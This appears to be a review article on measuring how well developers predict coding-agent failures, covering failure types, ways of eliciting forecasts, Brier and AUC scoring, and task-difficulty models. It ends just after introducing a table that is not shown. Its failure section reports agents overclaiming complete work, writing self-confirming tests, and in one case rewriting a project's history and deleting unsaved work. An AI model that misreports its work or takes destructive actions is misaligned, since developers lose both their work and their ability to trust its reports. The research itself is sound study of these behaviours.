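# Measuring how accurately users predict when a coding agent will fail

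## What it means to predict that a coding agent will fail

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a language model that reads a codebase, edits files, and runs commands and tests, repeating these steps until it reports that the task is finished. A developer describes the task in ordinary language and gets back changed code, usually with a short summary of what the agent did. Agents often succeed but sometimes fail, so users have to predict which will happen when they decide what to delegate, what to check and what to accept. Research on how accurate these predictions are draws on software engineering and on human factors, an older field that studies how pilots, ships' crews and plant operators come to rely on automated systems.

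### From request to final report

The program around the model runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The program sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. If the reply is a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. A single request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

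In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a teaching agent called Ark, using OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, and gave it ten maintenance tasks in the code of a toy online shop. In a typical run, Ark lists the project's files, reads the ones that look relevant and proposes a patch, which is a set of lines to remove and add. If the user approves the patch, Ark applies it and runs the project's tests. For one task, Ark received a bug report asking for the shop to reject orders with no customer or no products, without specifying which files to change. Ark took eight tool calls and about a minute, and the new code passed every test available to Ark. Valente then ran hidden tests and found that the repair was only partial, because the code raised the wrong type of error when a customer record lacked an id field.

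Every turn in Codex, a commercial coding agent, ends with a message to the developer, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The turn ends because the model has stopped calling tools, whether or not the code is correct. A claim that the work is finished is also model output, so the user has to decide how much to trust it.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Valente ran each task once and warns that the results may vary, since an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. A trace is the record of a run. It contains the plan if there is one, the actions, the tool output and the model's written reasoning. Ark keeps its trace in a plain text file, including malformed replies and the user's approval or rejection of the patch.

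### Ways a run can fail

The order bug is a case of wrong code that passes the tests. *EviACT* (2026), a paper on a program-repair agent, includes a manual audit of 100 patches that had passed the full test suite. The auditors judged 78 correct and 12 fitted to the tests rather than general repairs; they could not decide about the other 10. Tests that the agent writes itself are even weaker evidence. In one case from *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark for removing obsolete code, a Kimi model deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a test that passed because it only checked that the interface was gone. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found the same weakness in ten current agents working through long sequences of requests in 140 Python projects. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance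 of a mistake.

An agent can also write sound code that isn't what the developer wanted. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118 of them. In 27% of these episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. One developer asked for pagination, meaning page-by-page navigation, and got a list that loads more as the user scrolls. Often the request had left out a detail and the agent had filled it in plausibly. In 38% of episodes, the agent broke a constraint the developer had stated. An episode can count in more than one category. These percentages don't measure how often agents fail, because they cover only episodes in which a developer objected and leave out mistakes that developers fixed without comment or never noticed.

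An agent can also damage something else while doing its task. In another of Valente's tasks, Ark had to rename a function. It changed the definition and the visible test but missed some places that used the old name, and one module stopped working. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a compiler-based software framework, found that patches broke at least one existing test 16% of the time for the best of the Claude and Codex versions compared and 37% of the time for the worst. Damage that is hard to undo is much rarer. Tang and colleagues counted 11 cases among their 16,118, including one where an agent rewrote the project's history and deleted work that nobody had saved.

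Finally, an agent may report an unfinished job as done. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that had to update a contributor's pull request, a proposed change awaiting review. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request still showed conflicts. Of 435 work reports sampled from real sessions, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. Agents also misreport their work when nothing obstructs it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in the model's context window. In 68% of runs the agent did not open every file, even though one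 distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. In four out of five of those runs, the agent's final response either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files.

One run can fail in several of these ways at once, so anyone scoring predictions has to choose which ones count.

### Before, during and after the run

A user can predict failure at three moments, and each serves a different decision.

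Before the run, a developer decides whether to delegate the task. The developer with the order bug has the bug report, some knowledge of the codebase and whatever she has learned about the agent. If she puts the chance of success at 80%, she has made a before-run prediction. That prediction can affect how she delegates the task as well as whether she does. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the interviewers' own company, and found that much of the oversight came before any code existed. Developers forbade certain actions, drafted plans with the agent and cut large tasks into pieces. Knowing what the agent tends to get wrong helped them decide how much to spell out.

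While the agent works, the user has to decide whether to interrupt it. This means judging whether this run has gone wrong and whether it will recover if left alone, rather than whether similar tasks usually succeed. Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched closely enough to tell. They relied on rough signs, such as a run taking unusually long, and one had found that stopping an agent and starting over worked better than redirecting it. They mostly delegated small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch.

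After the run, the developer has the changed code, the test results and the agent's report, and must decide whether to accept the work. Her belief that the work is correct is an after-run judgement. She can also judge parts of the work separately. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a Cursor session in which the developer spotted one function call that the agent had wrongly changed, rejected that edit and went on to review the other five. Mistakes at this stage are serious because later work builds on what the developer accepts. In Cuadron and Gupta's sequences, requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code.

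Skill at one of these judgements need not carry over to another. A developer who knows from experience that agents miss call sites when they rename things may predict the rename failure, yet overlook the stale import in a long list of changes. Another who has never used an agent may still see at once that the order check raises the wrong error, because he knows Python and the shop. Monitoring requires a different skill, because the user must judge whether a wrong turn will matter before the run is finished. The evidence available for each judgement can also mislead in different ways. For example, a confident closing report can easily distort a judgement made after the run, but not a prediction made before it.

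The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues contain hints of this separation. Developers who prepared tasks carefully still treated passing tests as proof of correctness and the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and the lines "looked legit". Models show a loosely similar separation. The ten that Cuadron and Gupta tested completed between 66% and 84% of individual requests, but they were right 53% of the time when judging whether a finished implementation was correct, little better than a coin flip. This result is not direct evidence about people, but it shows that a model can be good at producing code and poor at judging it.

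### Mental model, trust, reliance and self-confidence

People predict an agent's failures using a mental model, which is a set of beliefs about what the agent can do and how it behaves. A crude example is "It handles small features well but loses track of renames." People often confuse mental models with trust, and much of the research measures trust instead.

*Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, describes how beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, which shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, a person's sense that the system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour, such as handing over the task or merging the patch. An operator may trust a system but not use it because switching it on takes too long. Conversely, in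 interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human teaching staff more to be right but turned to AI more often. A developer with a deadline and an unfamiliar library may likewise turn to a coding agent despite trusting other sources more.

A change in trust or reliance is poor evidence that a user's predictions have changed. Someone who accepts everything from an agent that is usually right will do well most of the time, even if they can't tell its good work from its bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. It found only 22 studies that measured this objectively, and 20 of those used novices, so they provide limited evidence about professional programmers.

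Users' confidence in their own checking is also separate from their prediction that the agent will fail. Lee and See list the operator's self-confidence among the influences on behaviour other than trust, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information from language models, measures it separately from trust for that reason. With coding agents, it matters most when a developer decides whether to accept the agent's work. She may expect the agent to make a mistake, be sure she would notice it, and still merge the same bad patch as a colleague who expects no mistake.

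### Right on average, wrong about the task at hand

Ark solved eight of Valente's ten tasks. A developer who has worked with it for a while might give every task an 80% chance of success. Her average prediction would exactly match Ark's success rate, but her predictions wouldn't distinguish the two tasks that failed, the order bug and the rename, from the eight that succeeded. If she had time to check only two results carefully, she would have to choose them at random, and about six times in ten she would miss both failures.

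A second developer gives the four new features 95%, four of the repairs and restructurings 90%, and the order bug and the rename 30% each. His average is also 80%. He checks the two tasks he doubts and finds both faults.

Lee and See distinguish three properties of trust in a system. Calibration is the match between trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. The first developer has calibration but lacks the other two. For predictions about separate tasks, the corresponding skill is discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks will succeed and which will fail.

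Failures do not seem to fall at random. If they did, there would be nothing to know beyond the average, and the first developer could not do better. Cuadron and Gupta built 280 sequences of 20 requests each and gave every sequence to ten models. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 16% of the sequences and all ten completed another 16%. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one sequence of either kind. Failures were concentrated in particular requests, and stronger models completed more of these requests rather than different ones.

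The test results, then, show a pattern in agents' failures, but people may not be able to see it from the request. Can anyone measure how well users predict failures on individual tasks, and separate what they know about the agent from their general optimism or pessimism? And which explanations, interface features, training and documentation make those predictions more accurate, rather than just more confident?

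## How to elicit predictions and score them

O'Brien's *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) proposes a simple way to measure how well people predict a code model's failures. O'Brien surveyed 199 researchers at an American university who program with language models, and interviewed 14 users. Most survey respondents used a chat window such as ChatGPT rather than an agent. Some interviewees had noticed that long or complicated prompts gave worse code, while others pasted in hundreds of lines and asked for several changes at once. One said that people who work together for a long time learn what each other can and can't do, but that Copilot, a code-completion tool, was too variable to learn this way.

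O'Brien proposed asking users what percentage of the time the model would produce an acceptable result for prompts from an existing benchmark, then comparing their answers with the measured results. The prompts should vary in length and complexity, because both affect how often models succeed and users may not have noticed this effect.

O'Brien suggested this for future research. Applying it to a coding agent takes more preparation, because the agent's success depends on many things besides the prompt and can change from one run to the next.

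### A protocol for coding agents

The tasks should resemble the work the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and they should range from easy to hard. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) argues that an agent's overall benchmark score doesn't show when it succeeds, and that developers should instead look at its results on tasks of similar difficulty. With a range of tasks, the researcher can check whether people's predictions follow the differences in the agent's results.

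Too many trivial and hopeless tasks would make prediction look easier than it is, since anyone can tell a typo fix from a rewrite of the database layer. Similarly, in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 language models whether they could answer test questions, and found that the link between the models' confidence and their performance collapsed when the analysis excluded questions on which all the models agreed.

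A strong agent may fail only five ordinary tasks in a hundred, which is too few to show much about anyone's ability to foresee failures. Choosing mostly hard tasks produces more failures, but it can make users look overconfident. If a developer's agent succeeds at 95% of her daily work and she predicts accordingly, she will look badly overconfident on a sample where it succeeds half the time. The researcher can weight the results back to everyday proportions, or tell participants the base rate, which is the share of all tasks in the sample at which the agent succeeds. A study that tells participants the base rate can't measure whether they know it, but can still fairly test whether they can pick out the failures.

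Next, the researcher has to hold the whole agent system constant, not just the model. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit, 2026) estimated the contribution of the scaffold (the program around the model) separately from the model's. Its results suggest that the environment and the grading setup also substantially affect measured performance. So the researcher should record the model version, scaffold, settings, standing instructions, tools and time limit, along with the environment and grading setup.

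The agent's version matters because agents improve quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of tasks from the history of real software projects, rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. If people make predictions before an update and the researcher runs the tasks after it, the scores won't separate their errors from the agent's improvement. Internet access can also spoil the results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent on public software projects for its August 2025 *Research Update* and had to discard runs in which the agent found the human developer's solution on GitHub.

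Participants then see the request, the repository and the agent's standing instructions, as a developer would before delegating. For each task, they state the probability that one run will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful template, although its predictors were agents rather than people. Before the run, the predicting agent could read the code and its history but couldn't edit files or run anything, because a predictor that starts solving the task may judge its own half-finished solution instead of the task's difficulty. The study also collected predictions a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the run, and once more when the patch was ready.

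Participants should not learn any outcomes until they have finished, unless the study is about learning. They should also receive the tasks in random order, because their beliefs about one task affect their expectations for the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. If a participant's final estimate of the assistant's accuracy on one kind of task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next kind was 3 to 4 points higher, even though the assistant's accuracy differed between the tasks.

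Finally, the agent attempts every task several times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each general assistance and customer service task, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. If an agent succeeds on four runs out of five, a person who predicted an 80% chance of success was about right. With a single run, the same prediction would look nearly right or badly wrong, depending on luck.

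### Ways of asking

Asking "Will it succeed, yes or no?" is quick, but the answer combines how risky the task seems with how much risk the person tolerates. Two developers may agree that a rename is riskier than a small new feature, yet one says yes to anything above a 50% chance of success while the other requires 90%. Moran and Whiting faced this problem with their models, which answered yes or no. Two models that agreed entirely about which questions were hard could look almost unrelated if one answered yes much more often, so they had to estimate the underlying agreement with a statistical model. Asking for a probability avoids much of this problem.

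People may not think hard about a probability when nothing depends on it, so economists often pay for accuracy. In one common scheme, a person who reports a probability *q* of success wins a fixed prize with chance 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the agent succeeds and 1 − *q*² if it fails. Reporting one's true belief gives the best chance of winning. Someone who believes the agent has an 80% chance of success expects to win 84% of the time if she reports 80%, compared with 83% if she reports 70%.

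That one point is a weak incentive, and saying 70% also raises her chance of a prize from 36% to 51% if the agent fails. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the scheme on students who had to report a probability that the experimenters had just told them. When the screen displayed the chances of winning for each possible answer, 41.5% of reports were false, and the false reports tended to drift towards 50%. When students were told only that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning, 21.7% were false and the drift disappeared. This matters for agents that usually succeed, because a pull towards 50% would hide overconfidence, meaning an average stated probability higher than the actual success rate. The paper also cites evidence that paying for accuracy generally works better than not paying. A sensible compromise is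 to pay, tell people that honesty is their best strategy, and show the formula only to those who ask, as one of 60 students did when given the chance afterwards.

Payment has other limits. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that these schemes assume people have no stake in the outcome itself, but a developer who persuaded her company to buy the agent has one. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) warns that paying for a belief about a choice can distort the choice. If a developer is paid only for predictions about tasks she delegates, she has a reason to delegate the predictable ones. Asking her about every task, and running the agent on every task whatever she chooses, removes that reason.

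A simpler bet can show how confident someone is in an estimate. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), people state a probability and then choose between keeping it and taking a plain gamble with an equivalent payoff. A developer who says 70% after watching fifty similar runs should be more willing to keep her answer than one who says 70% without ever having used the agent.

Researchers can also record which tasks people delegate. Delegation is a real decision, and it may be the only evidence of users' predictions in session logs, but it is a poor measure of belief. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) proposes that delegation depends on a person's motivation, the difficulty and risk of the task, and their trust in the system. A developer might delegate a throwaway script when she thinks the agent has a 40% chance of success, but keep a change to the payment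 system even when she thinks the chance is 95%. She might also keep a task because she enjoys it. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people relied on the assistant more when they thought it was accurate, but less when they felt confident in their own ability, even at the same estimate of its accuracy. Logs also don't show how the agent would have done on tasks the developer kept, so researchers can't check whether she was right to keep them.

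Asking developers to describe where the agent is likely to go wrong captures information that a probability leaves out. A developer might answer, "It'll change the definition and miss the places that call it." If the run fails for another reason, she was right to give a low probability of success, but her mental model was wrong. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a review of ways to study people's understanding of AI systems, recommends collecting a confidence rating and a written justification with every prediction. It also recommends using more than one method, because the results can disagree. In one study it cites, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better.

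Written answers take time to analyse, and the researcher needs to set rules for matching them to failures before seeing the outcomes. For most studies, a probability for every task and a sentence about the most likely failure would be enough. O'Brien also recommends separating people's overconfidence in the model from overconfidence in their own checking. To measure the second, researchers need to ask a separate question, such as "If the code contains a mistake, how likely are you to find it?", and then have people look for known errors.

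### Scores for accuracy, calibration and discrimination

The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Someone who gives a run a 90% chance of success scores 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The score is "proper", meaning that people get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

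A Brier score doesn't reveal why someone did badly. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out a standard way to split it into three parts. Group the tasks by stated probability. Suppose that a group contains *n* tasks, that the stated probability for them is *f*, and that a share *s* of them succeed. If *b* is the base rate for all *N* tasks, then:

- Reliability = (1/*N*) × Σ *n*(*f* − *s*)²
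- Resolution = (1/*N*) × Σ *n*(*s* − *b*)²
- Uncertainty = *b*(1 − *b*)
- Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far stated probabilities are from actual success rates. Despite the name, lower is better, and a perfectly calibrated person scores zero. Resolution measures how much success rates differ between tasks given different probabilities, so it is zero for anyone who gives every task the same probability. Uncertainty depends only on the tasks and the agent, and it equals the Brier score of someone who predicts the base rate for every task.

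That constant forecast is the natural standard of comparison. Skill is the proportion by which a person improves on it:

skill = 1 − (Brier score ÷ uncertainty)

A negative value means that the person would have done better to state the base rate every time. This can happen even to people who know a lot. Siegert gives the example of a forecaster who predicts six equally common kinds of event, whose true chances run from 5% to 55%. The forecaster gives the exact chance for five of the six kinds, but says 100% for the events with a 55% chance. That single error outweighs the benefit of the five exact forecasts, so the forecaster scores worse than someone who always says 30%.

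AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success received the higher probability, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Ties are common when people answer in round numbers, so studies need to state how they treat them. The formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues gives no credit for ties, so a person who gave the same answer every time would score 0 rather than 0.5. Studies should also calculate AUC for each person before averaging, because pooling everyone's answers confuses differences in people's caution with differences in task difficulty.

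Terms vary between papers. Moran and Whiting, for example, use "calibration" for the ability to rank, which most other papers call discrimination. Some studies also report expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and success rates within groups of similar answers.

The three-part split needs a fair amount of data because success rates vary more by chance when each group has few tasks, which inflates both reliability and resolution. In Siegert's simulations with 250 forecasts, the ordinary estimates of both were about a tenth too high. Corrections exist, but they don't remove the bias completely.

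Researchers can use the same approach for predictions of particular kinds of failure. Participants could divide 100% among, say, a correct patch, a wrong patch, and a correct patch that damages something else. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split to outcomes with more than two categories, and to proper scores in general.

### Three forecasters and ten tasks

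Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds at seven. Forecaster A gives every task a 0.9 probability of success. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to six of the successes and one failure, and 0.3 to the remaining success and two failures. Forecaster C gives 0.95 to each success and 0.85 to each failure.

| Forecaster | Mean stated probability | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
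| Always 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.154 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.2185 | 0.21 | 0.2185 | −0.04 | 1.0 |

A's squared errors are 0.01 for each of the seven successes and 0.81 for each of the three failures, which add up to 2.5, or 0.25 per task. A overestimates the success rate by 20 percentage points and gives successes and failures the same prediction.

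B makes two serious mistakes, giving 0.9 to a task that fails and 0.3 to one that succeeds, but still has the best Brier score. For the AUC, there are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a success and a failure. B ranks 12 pairs correctly, ties on eight and ranks one wrongly. Each tie counts as half, so B's AUC is 16/21, or 0.76.

C ranks every success above every failure but still gets a worse Brier score than someone who answers 0.7 each time. Almost all of C's score comes from three failed tasks to which C gave 0.85. Subtracting 0.22 from each of C's answers would correct the average and lower the score to 0.17 without changing the ranking. The remaining error comes from the gap between 0.95 and 0.85, which is much too small to reflect how different the tasks are.

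Whether C is a good forecaster depends on what the predictions are for. If C's team has time to check three patches, it can find every failure by checking the three with the lowest numbers. But if the team merges everything above 0.8 without checking, it will merge all three bad patches. With B's numbers, it would merge only one.

Always predicting 0.7 is a slightly unfair baseline, because nobody knows before the runs that the agent will succeed on exactly seven of the ten tasks. A real study could estimate the base rate from the agent's results on earlier, similar tasks. It would also need far more than ten tasks, since a result like B's could easily be luck.

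### The best score anyone could get

Even a perfect forecaster will have a Brier score above zero if the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. Let *p* be the agent's true chance of success on a task, and let *q* be the stated probability. The expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* equals *p*, which is why honest answers score best. The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not depend on the prediction, so the best possible expected Brier score for a set of tasks is the mean of *p*(1 − *p*).

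If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on half the tasks and a 50% chance on the rest, the base rate is 70%, and a user who predicts 70% every time has an expected score of 0.21. A user who knew the true chance for every task would average 0.17, the mean of 0.09 and 0.25. Her skill would be only 0.19, and her AUC over many runs would be about 0.74. Nobody could do better before the run, even though these results look mediocre. If the agent had a 70% chance on every task, the best possible expected score would be 0.21, and there would be no difference in risk between tasks for users to detect.

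Researchers can estimate this limit by running each task several times. If a share *s* of a task's *K* runs succeed, *s*(1 − *s*) estimates *p*(1 − *p*). This estimate is too low on average, and multiplying it by *K*/(*K* − 1), which is 1.25 for five runs, corrects the bias. Rabanser and colleagues report outcome consistency, the mean of (2*s* − 1)². Subtracting it from 1 and dividing by 4 gives the uncorrected estimate, so a published consistency score of 0.6 would imply a limit of about 0.10.

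The limit doesn't apply to after-run judgements. Once the patch exists, it is either correct or not, so a good enough reviewer could in principle get a Brier score of zero. A person's score may therefore improve after the run simply because the outcome no longer depends on chance. Researchers who compare before-run predictions with after-run judgements need to allow for this.

### What counts as success

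All these scores depend on how the researcher decides whether a run succeeded. METR's *Research Update* shows how much this can matter. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's work passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

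METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches, one per task, and asked whether the project could merge them without substantial extra work. None qualified. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that patches that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original work had taken. These were rough judgements by people who don't maintain the projects, and both projects have high standards. The figures describe early-2025 agents and shouldn't serve as estimates for current ones.

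Suppose a developer had given each of these tasks a 40% chance of success. If success meant passing the tests, she would be almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.24. If it meant passing the review, she would be overconfident by 40 points, yet her Brier score would improve to 0.16, because a set of tasks with no successes is very easy to score well on. Anyone who predicted 0% for every task would get a perfect score of zero. Brier scores based on different definitions of success are therefore not comparable. Her AUC under the review would be undefined, since there would be no successes to compare with the failures.

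Human review has its own errors. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. To estimate that inconsistency, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. If nobody could predict which of these patches a maintainer would reject, the best possible expected Brier score on them would be 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.22.

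Automated tests can wrongly fail or pass a solution. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests failed working solutions because they required details the request never mentioned, while others checked too little and passed incomplete solutions. When a faulty test rejects a working solution, a person who correctly predicted that it would work appears overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues took their 100 tasks from this benchmark, so their scores probably contain some of this noise. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration on a customer-service benchmark improved markedly when they excluded the 24 of its 50 tasks that contained errors.

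The question put to participants should define success, because "Will it pass the project's hidden tests?" and "Would you merge it without changes?" can have different right answers for the same patch. A careful study would separately record the test result, the review decision and any damage elsewhere in the code. It would also have two people review at least some of the patches to measure how often they disagree.

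### Testing a cue

A cue is anything shown to users that might change their prediction, such as an explanation, the agent's plan, a confidence score or a warning. To find out whether a cue helps, the researcher shows it to a random half of the participants, has everyone judge the same tasks, and scores all the predictions against the same runs. A better Brier score alone doesn't show that the cue helped people tell which tasks will fail. If participants say 0.5 for all ten tasks in the example above, and a reassuring message moves them all to 0.7, their Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21, but they still have no idea which three tasks will fail. The same message would make A's score worse.

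Discrimination, calibration and mean confidence therefore need separate measurement. A rearrangement of the Brier score in Vieira's *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) shows why. It splits the score into three parts, none of which can be negative:

- the squared difference between the spread of the predictions and the spread of the outcomes, both measured as standard deviations;
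- a penalty for imperfect correlation between predictions and outcomes;
- the squared difference between the mean prediction and the base rate.

Adding the same amount to every prediction changes only the last part. If a cue adds 0.05 to each of B's answers, B's mean confidence rises from 0.72 to 0.77, the Brier score worsens from 0.154 to 0.1585, and the AUC stays at 0.76. In practice, people who already say 0.95 can't go up by much, so a reassuring cue will usually move high answers closer together as well as raise them. The AUC still won't change as long as the answers stay in the same order.

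It also helps to compare average confidence on successful and failed runs. A useful cue widens the gap between the two by making people more confident about runs that succeed, less confident about runs that fail, or both, while a cue that only raises confidence raises it about equally for both. On average, B gives 0.81 to the successes and 0.50 to the failures, and the extra 0.05 doesn't change that gap of 0.31.

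Kaddour and colleagues applied this test to agents reviewing finished patches. They told some of the agents to look for bugs before giving a probability, which lowered confidence and improved calibration. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, confidence fell by 0.11 on correct patches and 0.12 on incorrect ones, and the AUC went from 0.58 to 0.55, so the instruction made the model more pessimistic but no better at spotting bad patches. Rescaling its original answers with a formula fitted to the outcomes gave much better calibration. For Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell by 0.08 on correct patches and 0.16 on incorrect ones, and the AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. This suggests that the model got better at telling correct patches from incorrect ones, although the difference between the two falls could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

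Studies with people will face the same difficulty. With 100 tasks, one of Kaddour and colleagues' AUCs was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75. Having more participants judge the same 100 tasks gives a better estimate of how people judge those tasks, but doesn't show whether the result would hold for other tasks. If a small study finds higher confidence and no change in AUC, it has shown that the cue raises confidence. Researchers can conclude that the cue does nothing else only if the interval around the change in AUC is narrow enough to rule out a useful improvement.

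## How well failures can be predicted from tasks and by the agents themselves

A developer who predicts a coding agent's failures with an AUC of 0.65 may be doing badly or about as well as anyone could. To tell which, researchers need to know how well a statistical model could predict failures from the same tasks, how well the agent could predict its own failures, and how much the outcomes depended on chance.

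### Features of the task

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, published in August 2026, covers 45,769 tasks from 1,553 mostly Python projects. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model, attempted each task an average of about five times. It succeeded on every run for 49.8% of the tasks, failed on every run for 32.5%, and had mixed results on the other 17.7%. The researchers trained machine-learning models on four fifths of the tasks, using 54 numerical features of each task. On the remaining fifth, the best models predicted whether at least one run would succeed with an AUC of 0.863. They also explained 41% of the variance in pass rates, meaning the share of runs that succeeded on each task.

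The most informative features came from the reference solution, the known correct change to the code. Tasks were harder when this solution deleted many lines or consisted of scattered edits. A user doesn't have the reference solution, so a fairer comparison leaves these features out. The AUC was 0.839 using only the repository and the wording of the request, and 0.599 using the wording alone.

The 0.839 may still overstate how well the model predicts failures. The researchers split the data by task, and each project supplied about 29 tasks, so most test tasks came from projects the model had seen in training. It could have partly learned which projects the agent struggles with. This makes the model more comparable to a developer who has used the agent on one codebase for months than to one opening an unfamiliar project. The 0.599 probably understates how well failures can be predicted from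 a request, because the wording features count things like pronouns per sentence and don't capture what the user is asking for.

Developers can often guess how large a change will be, but size can be a misleading predictor of whether an agent will fail. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. All 19 agents failed on 55 of the tasks, and 12 of those needed at most ten changed lines in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that each of the 12 would take a developer less than an hour. In one, a plotting library doubled a figure's resolution every time a program saved and reloaded it on certain screens, and the correct fix took three lines. The best agent found the right file for all 12 tasks and edited it in ten, but still solved none. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute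 these failures to gaps in the agents' knowledge of the domain and of how the software fits together. Stricter grading may also have contributed, since these tasks had about twice as many tests that a fix had to pass as equally small tasks that every agent solved.

*Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) also found that the number of edits is a poor guide to difficulty, and that the amount of code understanding a task required predicted errors on SWE-bench Verified more reliably. A newer system, *DARE* (2026), uses difficulty predictions to decide what help to give an agent. It matches the help to the group of features that makes a task look hard, which raised success on nine difficult tasks from 54.7% to 79.6%.

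### Task difficulty and agent ability

A model trained on one agent's results doesn't show how another agent will do. Ge and colleagues addressed this with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. In their version, agents are the students and coding tasks are the questions:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

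The two θ terms are the abilities of the language model and of the scaffold around it, and β is the difficulty of the task. If the combined ability equals the difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the combined ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher.

Ge and colleagues first estimated agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties from public benchmark results. They described each task numerically, for example by having a language model grade how much specialist knowledge it needed and how easily someone could verify the result. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from these numbers and used it to estimate the difficulty of tasks no agent had attempted.

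The table gives AUCs for such new tasks, using the language model's grades. GSO tasks involve making software faster, and Terminal-Bench tasks involve working at the command line.

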